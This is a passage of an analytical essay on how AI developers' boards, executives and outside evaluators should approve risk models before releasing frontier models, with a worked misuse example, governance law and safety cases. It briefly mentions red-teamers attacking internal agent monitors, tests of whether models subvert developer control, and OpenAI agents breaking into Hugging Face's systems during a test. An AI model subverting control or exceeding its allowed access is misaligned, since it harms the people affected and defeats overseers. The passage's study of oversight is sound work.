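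The reports estimate both overall risk and *marginal risk*, which is the risk that Anthropic adds given what other developers are already doing. If a decision to go ahead depends partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must both approve it. GovAI presents this as an additional commitment for special cases.

The worked example shows why this case deserves special treatment. Suppose that a rival has already released an equally capable AI model with no safeguards, and that every attacker can get it. Each of the 20 attempts a year now has a 0.2% chance of success instead of 0.1%, so the industry has added 0.02 catastrophes a year, twice the company's limit. But the company's own release adds nothing, because attackers can already get the same help from the rival's model. The company should hold its AI model back if it judges by overall risk, but can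 release it with no safeguards if it judges by marginal risk. No capability test can settle which measure to use, and executives who are losing customers to the rival will find marginal risk very attractive.

OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards after a rival's dangerous release, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. But the *Preparedness Framework* requires no special board approval for this, so the decision stays with the chief executive unless the directors intervene.

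Anthropic's policy has historically left decisions about ordinary releases to management. Under the March 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of the policy) approved the risk assessment and decided whether to release the model. They shared the decision and the underlying report with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy itself, after consulting the Trust.

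Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 does not immediately show who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous AI model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

| What the board might approve | OpenAI | Anthropic |
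|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Leadership decides; the committee oversees material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* | Board approved changes under the 2025 policy, after consulting the Trust |
| Risk model | Safety Advisory Group approves threat models | Board and Trust approval in special cases involving marginal risk |
| Release | Chief executive decides; the committee can halt it and has an "effective approval right" | Two executives decided under the 2025 policy; the prospectus leaves the final say unclear |

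### The Trust behind Anthropic's board

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to pursue the company's mission and the interests of people affected by its conduct, as well as stockholders' profits (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argues that this legal form does not make directors accountable to anyone except stockholders, or give them a reason to act in the public's interest. The company therefore created the Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and gave it a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the board.

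The Trust's power over a release is indirect. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that the Trust does not manage daily operations, and NDTV Profit reports that the powers in the prospectus do not let it dismiss the chief executive. It can elect and remove directors, who can instruct or replace him. Trustees who objected to a planned launch would have to persuade the existing directors to stop it, or find new directors before the launch date. The approval required in marginal-risk cases is therefore an important exception, because it involves the trustees before the company acts.

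Accounts of the Trust's majority differ. Stokel-Walker writes that the Trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders, who together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, control the election of the other three. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes one of the Trust's four seats as "trickier" than the rest and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If the Trust cannot freely fill that seat, it can count on only three directors it chose and would need a fourth vote to stop anything. Thezvi also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

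The board also has a safety and risk committee. Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Standard, that its two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has presumably seen many disputes over safety evidence, although drug companies can usually test a safety concern in a trial. A committee of two can meet at short notice, but if one member is absent or has a conflict of interest, only one person is left to do its work.

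### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta also gave the decision to management in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind's framework allowed an AI model that had reached one of its critical capability levels to be generally released only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had judged the safety case adequate. The bodies it named to review its response plans, such as the AGI Safety Council, were internal councils, not committees of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Since these reviewers had to judge an argument for safety as well as a recommendation, they came fairly close to approving a risk model. At Meta, a leadership team could ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release.

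Board oversight is also weaker at Meta than at most companies. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman, and he controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he could vote out directors who overruled him on a release.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

The strongest legal support for this view is Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, board committees or outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe that the matter is within the person's professional or expert competence, and the company must have chosen that person with reasonable care. A director who relies on a competent red team's report that the safeguards block 90% of harmful assistance does not ordinarily have to test them herself.

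The condition about competence is hard to meet for AI risk models. A red team's members are experts on breaking safeguards, but they may know nothing about how many would-be attackers give up, and it is not obvious that anyone is an expert on how many people will attempt a biological attack next year. Directors would find it harder to defend relying on such a figure than relying on an accountant, and very hard if someone had told them the figure was a guess.

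Delaware law also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for monitoring the company and reporting problems to the board. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out this duty in the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors can be liable if they never set up such a system or if they consciously ignore the one they have. Liability is hard to establish, because the court required "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight", according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. According to the same article, piecemeal controls at the operating level do not satisfy the duty, because directors must consider the whole enterprise.

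In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries proceed after a listeria outbreak linked to the company's ice cream killed three people. The company argued that it had followed food-safety regulations and that its managers had dealt with safety in the ordinary course of business. The court held that the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system of its own for overseeing food safety: no committee, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure that required managers to report on it. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

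A court would plausibly regard catastrophic misuse in the same way at a company that makes only frontier AI models. A board with no safety committee and no regular reports on dangerous capabilities would then risk liability. OpenAI and Anthropic both have committees, which is at least part of what Blue Bell lacked. But the *Caremark* test is whether directors tried in good faith to stay informed, so a board could pass it even if its regular reports were based on a risk model that was wrong by a factor of twenty.

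Courts have also been reluctant to apply *Caremark* to directors who merely misjudge business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed *Caremark* claims against the directors of Citigroup, which had lost heavily on subprime mortgages, because the duty does not make directors liable for failing to predict losses. Underestimating how many attackers will try to misuse an AI model looks more like Citigroup's mistake than like a board ignoring its company's lawbreaking.

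Shareholders generally bring *Caremark* suits on the company's behalf to recover the company's losses, so someone injured in an attack could not use one to recover for the injury. OpenAI's nonprofit is unusual because the Delaware Department of Justice treats the state's attorney general as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity".

### What the EU code and California require

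The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, largely adopts the division between managing and supervising. Signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, managing the risk itself, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A board committee or another suitable independent body can take on oversight, while executives manage the risk. Assigning oversight to a committee does not in itself require the committee to approve a risk model. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

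OpenAI meets the code through a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is the official provider of its most capable models in the EU. The subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk there. However, the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, and under that framework the chief executive decides. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not specify what the Irish directors can do if they disagree with him.

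California's SB 53 gives companies even more freedom. A large developer must publish a framework describing the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its safety processes, but it chooses who approves what. The law also requires developers to run an anonymous channel through which employees who work on catastrophic risk can report dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A tester who thinks that nobody has checked the 90% figure can therefore tell the board without relying on her manager's summary.

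SB 53 may also strengthen *Caremark* indirectly. It requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that releases an AI model in breach of its own framework may be breaking the law. A board that ignored repeated warnings of such breaches would look more like Blue Bell's than Citigroup's. The law would still not help anyone who complained that the company had followed its framework but used bad numbers.

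### Overseeing a method the board has not examined

In most of a company's business, directors can judge a method by its results. If the finance director's forecasts are wrong three quarters in a row, the board can lose confidence in him without examining how he made them. Directors can't judge the risk model this way. Even if the sceptic in the worked example is right to expect 0.04 extra catastrophes a year, the chance of five years without one is about 82%, compared with 99% if the company is right. After five years without a catastrophe, the directors would therefore still have little evidence about which estimate to believe.

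The directors could instead check the procedure by asking whether the advisers received both reports, whether anyone dissented, and whether the red team had enough time. These questions can uncover carelessness and pressure to meet a launch date. But suppose the directors receive a two-page summary that gives an estimate of 0.002 against a limit of 0.01 and says the advisers unanimously recommend release. Every procedural question may have a satisfactory answer, yet the summary would not reveal that the number of attempts came from a consultant's report, or that eight more attempts a year would take the estimate over the limit. Directors who don't know that the calculation includes the number of attempts have no reason to ask about it.

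A defender of executive approval could reply that directors can ask management for other kinds of results, such as how many jailbreaks outsiders found after each release, how long the company took to fix them, and how often a later test showed that an earlier one had underestimated an AI model. If the company promised to fix jailbreaks in two weeks and keeps taking six, the board can act on that without knowing anything about machine learning. This is a good reply for the parts of a risk model that can be checked against such results. It does not help with attackers who never use the company's service, or with threat scenarios that nobody thought of.

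OpenAI's committee has a particular reason to examine the risk model early. It can halt a release that the thresholds permit, but to use this power sensibly it needs a reason to distrust the thresholds, and many such reasons lie in the model's assumptions. If the committee first sees those assumptions just before a launch, it must either halt the release on a hunch or trust the executives. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the nonprofit can call on the company's staff and technology to support its mission, and if the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, its board decides. The committee could therefore ask the engineers to explain the calculation months before any launch.

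Directors can oversee executives without approving the risk model themselves. They can read it, question its owner, record their doubts and leave the approval to the chief executive. Executives could then still change the risk model quickly, and the directors would not have to defend it later as their own. But the directors would not have an approval deadline that forces them to decide whether their doubts are serious, so they could record the same doubts at several meetings in a row.

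Executives have a much weaker claim to set the limit itself, which is a question of values, and they are usually the ones under pressure to launch. At OpenAI, paragraph 8 bars directors from considering stockholders' profits when they make decisions on safety. The *Preparedness Framework* gives the chief executive the decision to accept the remaining risk, and paragraph 8 does not mention decisions he makes in that role.

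## The view that outsiders must validate the risk model before the board signs

Few directors could test a risk model themselves, and the staff who could are usually the people who built it or their close colleagues. Supporters of this view therefore want someone with no stake in the launch to test the model, and they want the directors to read that person's opinion before they vote.

METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows what an outsider can add. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Some of Anthropic's evidence came from an internal survey on how people used the model. METR criticized the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and noticed that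 Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on newer evidence that included its own tests.

METR accepted the result but rejected the reasoning. This was reassuring for anyone deciding whether to keep offering Opus 4.6, but it should have worried a board about to rely on the same reasoning for a more capable model that the newer evidence did not cover. However, METR published its review in May 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and supporters of this view want the outside opinion before the board signs.

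### Four kinds of outsider

| Form | What the outsiders examine | Access they need | Who receives their findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Controls and decisions, and possibly capability tests | Potentially everything | The board |
| Commissioned review or audit | Whatever they and the company agree on | Documents and answers to questions, sometimes systems to test | The company, and often the public |
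| Embedded evaluators | Training, safeguards, incidents and internal use | Up to roughly an employee's | The company, and the public after redactions |
| Government review | The AI model itself | The AI model before release | The government |

Internal auditors are outsiders only in the sense that they report to the board and should not have built what they check. Gomez and colleagues divide auditors' work at an AI developer into three levels. At the level of the AI model, an auditor in the worked example would test whether the safeguards stop 90% of the help. This check is the most direct but also the most expensive, and its results go out of date fastest because attackers keep finding new tricks. At the system level, she would test whether staff would notice a jailbreak and could contain it, but the board would not learn how often jailbreaks succeed. At the governance level, she would look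 at who decided on the release and what information they had. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but a company can have good paperwork and still be insecure. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies but left known weaknesses unpatched, which hackers exploited in 2017.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour a combination for AI developers. A chief audit executive on the company's staff would keep the most sensitive material in-house and bring in specialists where her team lacks expertise. Without those specialists, auditors recruited from the safety team might end up checking controls they had helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs to see the company's secrets and may also be selling the company consultancy.

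Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI releases at about 110 days, so a developer could launch three models between audits. A narrower "rapid assurance" review takes six to eight weeks, so a developer that planned ahead could fit one in before a launch. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking the governance of frontier developers as a whole, so internal audit at these companies was mostly a proposal.

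### What outside reviewers have done

Commissioned reviewers have a longer record, much of it from METR. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves). Another METR employee did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. The 90% figure in the worked example needs this kind of test because it is a claim about how well a safeguard works against someone trying to defeat it.

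A reviewer who sees only documents can find gaps in a developer's argument but is unlikely to discover that one of the developer's responses is false. In the first of the five reviews, according to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them.

METR had much better access in the autumn of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff and saw test results for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration. Anthropic had earlier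 reported 1.7-fold, and METR attributed the difference to the unreleased models in its data.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra read the report as meaning that Anthropic had probably crossed this threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the investigation. Hers is one person's reading, and Anthropic had yet to publish its own comparison with the policy. But directors about to approve a risk model for automated research would want to know that an informed outsider thought the company had probably already crossed its own threshold.

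### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow training as it happens and ask the engineers about it, instead of depending on what the company chooses to send, as ordinary reviewers do.

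Anthropic's arrangement with METR came close to fulfilling the promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the AI models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

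METR is in the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological security, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which is the chapter most like the worked example. The people checking the risk of a biological attack are therefore more restricted than the people checking whether AI agents misbehave. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

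OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or what happens inside them. Apollo's part is the closest to validating a risk model. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will spend four months assessing four claims:

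- training did not give the AI models an incentive to subvert their developers' control;
- strong tests do not provoke them into doing so;
- they have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

An evaluator's opinion on these claims could be useful to a board, since each claim is specific enough for the evaluator to reject. But the claims are about AI models that act against their developers, so the number of outside attackers would still be unexamined.

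OpenAI's terms are also more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not already approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

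### Reviews by government

Officials don't depend on the developer for their salaries, and a government can pass a law compelling a company to cooperate. The United States has so far chosen a voluntary scheme. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the government asks for a month's access to advanced AI models before publication, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but PPC Land reports that President Trump put off signing it after industry objected. A month's access would allow officials to run their own capability tests and check the company's estimate of uplift, but it would not by itself show them the company's assumptions about how many people will attempt an attack.

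*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the logic of California's SB 53. Companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims. Singer and colleagues think California still has to strengthen the "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the organisations and methods needed for much of the verifying.

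Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors. SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have it keep a register of AI auditors. A register would help a board find an auditor, but the auditor would still need criteria for deciding what passes.

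### The White House Accord

The leading American developers have also promised outside audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document one page long. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the wording:

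- internal controls monitor the AI models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they act as their developers intend) during training and deployment;
- an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that problems are fixed.

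The main American developers have agreed for the first time on how an outsider's findings should reach directors. But the auditor's task is narrow. In the worked example, an auditor could truthfully report that the safeguards blocked the requests the company intended them to block, without asking whether they stop 90% of the help an attacker wants. The four layers also do not require the committee to approve a risk model, or to wait for the auditor's report before a release.

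Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards but did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord defines neither who is qualified to carry out an assessment nor what independence requires. Her firm sells AI audits, so she benefits if companies must hire accredited assessors, but she is right that these definitions are missing. Without them, two companies could both claim to have complied with the Accord after assessments of very different quality.

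OpenAI's programme is the clearest sign of implementation. The company said in its announcement that the embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Some of that work goes well beyond checking that controls operate, and some is closer to technical help. Goodfire's main audience, for example, is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

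### Who chooses the outsider

An auditor who depends on a client's money has a reason to give favorable findings. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Under the insurers' rules described earlier, Anthropic would have to consider both the fee and the companies' other business before treating Accenture as independent.

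Nonprofits that raise their own money don't depend on fees from the companies they assess. One of them, METR, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But they still need companies to give them access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff they speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) An evaluator who publishes harsh findings may fear the company won't invite her back.

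Developers may also remove evidence from what the evaluators publish. Infobae reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful in its autumn investigation, and METR acknowledged that readers must trust its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

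Redaction is a smaller problem for a board than it looks. Anthropic's directors can ask for the full report even if the public cannot have it. Directors are worse off when management has chosen the evaluator and limited the questions, because even the full report will lack evidence that the evaluator never collected. The obvious remedy is for the safety committee to appoint the evaluator, agree the scope and receive the report before executives can comment on it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

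Even if a committee appointed the experts, directors would still have a reason to accept a favourable but shallow opinion, because Delaware protects directors who rely on experts. The pool of experts is also small. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI, while another writer works at Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI. These connections don't imply that they did poor work, but a rule excluding everyone with a connection to a major developer might leave very few people who could validate the risk models.

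Two members of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on users' posts, want outsiders to have the power to decide as well as advise. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) propose independent bodies with funding that an AI company cannot withdraw, members it can dismiss only for cause, and standards it cannot change for convenience. These bodies would publish the reasons for their decisions, some of which would bind the company. Yoshino and Lemos report that the Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions, with binding rulings on posts, and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or part.

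That record is encouraging, but restoring a post costs Meta very little, while a ruling against a major release could cost an AI developer billions of dollars. A company could accept inexpensive rulings for years without showing how it would respond to an expensive one. Yoshino and Lemos are more persuasive on how much risk is acceptable, because a body that represents people in many countries might have an authority on that question that a red team lacks.

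### What an auditor can say without a standard

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company did not write. No comparable rules specify how to show that an AI risk model is right. An auditor who uses the company's own safety framework as her standard can confirm that staff ran the required tests and that the right people signed the forms. The company in the worked example could pass both checks and still have an estimate that is too low by a factor of twenty. Readers might also take her favourable report as approval of the AI model. Desai warns that customers can mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement, and directors can make the same mistake.

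Standards for evaluators have begun to appear. One of them, AEF-1, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations (METR, 2025). It should make evaluations more comparable, but even a highly independent evaluator may have no agreed way to decide whether 20 attempts a year is a reasonable assumption.

The best reply is that a validator can find a risk model wrong even without a recognised way to prove one right. METR did not need an auditing standard to see that a missing answer did not mean "no". Likewise, the validator's report in the misuse example would be useful even if he declined to give an overall verdict. A board can ask for this kind of opinion now, provided the validator lists what he tested, what he could not test, and which untested assumptions could reverse the decision.

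### Time and numbers

Even a well-chosen evaluator may not have enough time. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones, they had two days on site at first, and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

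Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and have been examined for decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. But six people could examine one risk model, particularly if the board told them which assumptions the release depended on.

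Outside validators would need to start early. They could test much of the risk model months before a launch, including the threat scenarios, the baseline and the company's record of fixing jailbreaks. They couldn't test the uplift and the safeguards until the new AI model was nearly finished, when every extra week costs the company sales. If the board wants an outside opinion on the uplift and the safeguards before it signs, it has to reserve time for that testing in the launch schedule before anyone announces a date.

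## The view that boards should endorse a limited argument, or withhold endorsement

Even a good validator may be able to tell the board only which parts of a risk model she could test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, describes a "lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field and finds that new safety practices at AI developers often fit badly with established ways of managing risk. Some people conclude that directors should not endorse the risk model, but a more limited argument that one use of one AI model is safe enough, with the argument's weak points written down. Others conclude that directors should endorse nothing, and that the company should not release the AI model until someone can show that the risk model is right.

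### What directors accept when they endorse a safety case

The more modest option is for the board to endorse a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top. They are supposed to keep it up to date from the start of development until the system is retired, so a board that first sees it in the week of the launch is seeing it very late.

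*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence that the arguments are true, and the scope within which all this holds. Much of the content could come straight out of a risk model, but directors who endorse a safety case accept only one conclusion about one AI model. A bad assumption should then do less damage, because the next release needs a new case. (In practice, staff will be tempted to copy the old one.)

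### The misuse example as a safety case

Suppose the company in the misuse example rewrites its risk estimate as a safety case, using the validator's figures. The objective is still to add no more than 0.01 catastrophes a year, and the scope is the monitored online service. The main claim is that offering the AI model there meets the objective, and it depends on three smaller claims:

- about 20 people or groups a year make a serious attempt, and the release brings no more;
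- about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI;
- the AI model, with its safeguards working, raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than half.

If all three claims are true, the release adds at most 20 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.01 catastrophes a year.

By the validator's figures, the AI model triples an attacker's chance of success, and the safeguards cut that increase from 200% to 40%. On these figures, the claim about uplift is true by a small margin, but it would be false if the safeguards stopped less than 75% of the help. He found much less evidence for the other two claims, and none that the release won't attract more attackers.

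Then somebody has to attack the argument. Safety engineers call a reason for doubting it a *defeater*, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) provides a checklist of them. Its examples concern cyberattacks, but several apply here:

- **Shifting meanings.** "Uplift" may mean something more demanding in the main claim than in the evidence below it. The company's tests might measure whether a novice can answer questions about laboratory work, while the claim is about whether he can carry out an attack.
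- **Completeness.** The 80% figure assumes that the red team tried every important way around the safeguards. The case should state this as a claim of its own, so that someone can dispute it.
- **Conflicts between cases.** The company's safety case for cyberattacks might assume that trusted researchers get looser filters, while its biology case assumes that everyone gets strict ones.
- **One-sided evidence.** Staff should look for evidence against the claim, and include at least one method of attack that nobody discusses in the literature.

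The company can answer a doubt with new evidence, change the safety case to avoid it, or admit that it has no answer. It has no answer to doubts about the number of attackers. The directors could then endorse only the claim about uplift (how much the AI model helps an attacker), which someone has tested, and record the number of attackers as an assumption they have chosen to make. This would be more honest than endorsing the estimate of 0.008, but it would tell the public less, because the directors would no longer be vouching for how many catastrophes will follow.

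### How far developers have got

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. The proposal covers training, not release. OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

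卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After the training team finishes its safety case, someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must immediately begin its plan for pausing all affected runs.

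Giving each reviewer a veto is stricter than the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. It also suits a safety case, because one sound objection can refute an argument that everyone else accepts. But only managers have a veto. The board's Safety and Security Committee gets access to the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it, but neither's approval is required. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally give the board and the technical staff vetoes too. He calls the guidelines a good list to aspire to, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about the "enumeration pattern". Presumably he means that a company can list the risks it knows about, answer each one, and still miss a risk that nobody listed.

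The guidelines do not cover use inside the company or release to customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By mid-November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before going to customers. This is the company's own description, and it does not show how good the safety cases are.

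Other developers have taken smaller steps. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic planned to write an "affirmative case" on the risks from AI models that pursue the wrong goals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has said that some developers are exploring documentation inspired by safety cases.

Researchers have been fairly modest about what these documents can establish. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned against expecting high confidence from the safety case sketches that people could write in 2024, which were meant to map the uncertainties. AISI was also unsure how much formal structure an AI safety case needs, since most of the crucial details depend on scientific debate about experiments. Arranging the claims in a tree cannot resolve that debate, but it can help a director find the claim in dispute.

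### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known warning about safety cases comes from the British military. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. According to Charles Haddon-Cave's government-commissioned *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, and another company, QinetiQ, had an independent role.

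Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people involved treated it as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for one version at more than £3 million and notes that the exercise diverted resources from managing safety.

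This history should worry anyone who wants an AI developer's board to sign safety cases. Directors might well think an AI model "safe anyway" after several releases without a catastrophe, although a few years without one are weak evidence. The Nimrod safety case also had many of the features that reassure a board, such as expert contractors, an independent company and a thick file. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave described "paper safety" as the result of faults in military safety cases generally, including obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the equipment, and audits that looked only at process.

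He found that a skilful and careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He did not conclude that the military should abandon safety cases, but he wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", presumably so that authors would start by looking for danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the UK MAA's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

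Safety cases have defenders in other industries. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson responds to the suggestion that companies like safety cases for commercial reasons. He argues that complying was neither cheap nor easy, and that the requirement made operators take much more responsibility for managing their own hazards. He and Haddon-Cave can both be right, since a safety case that takes a great deal of effort may still be a bad one. The Nimrod's failure gives directors a strong reason to distrust a long document that contains no bad news, but a much weaker reason to go back to signing an estimate, which can leave out the same bad news.

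### What a conditional endorsement would record

A board could guard against paper safety by recording the limits of its endorsement in the minutes. The record below combines entries from insurance law, banking guidance, OpenAI's guidelines and the research on safety cases. No rule or company policy discussed so far prescribes the whole record.

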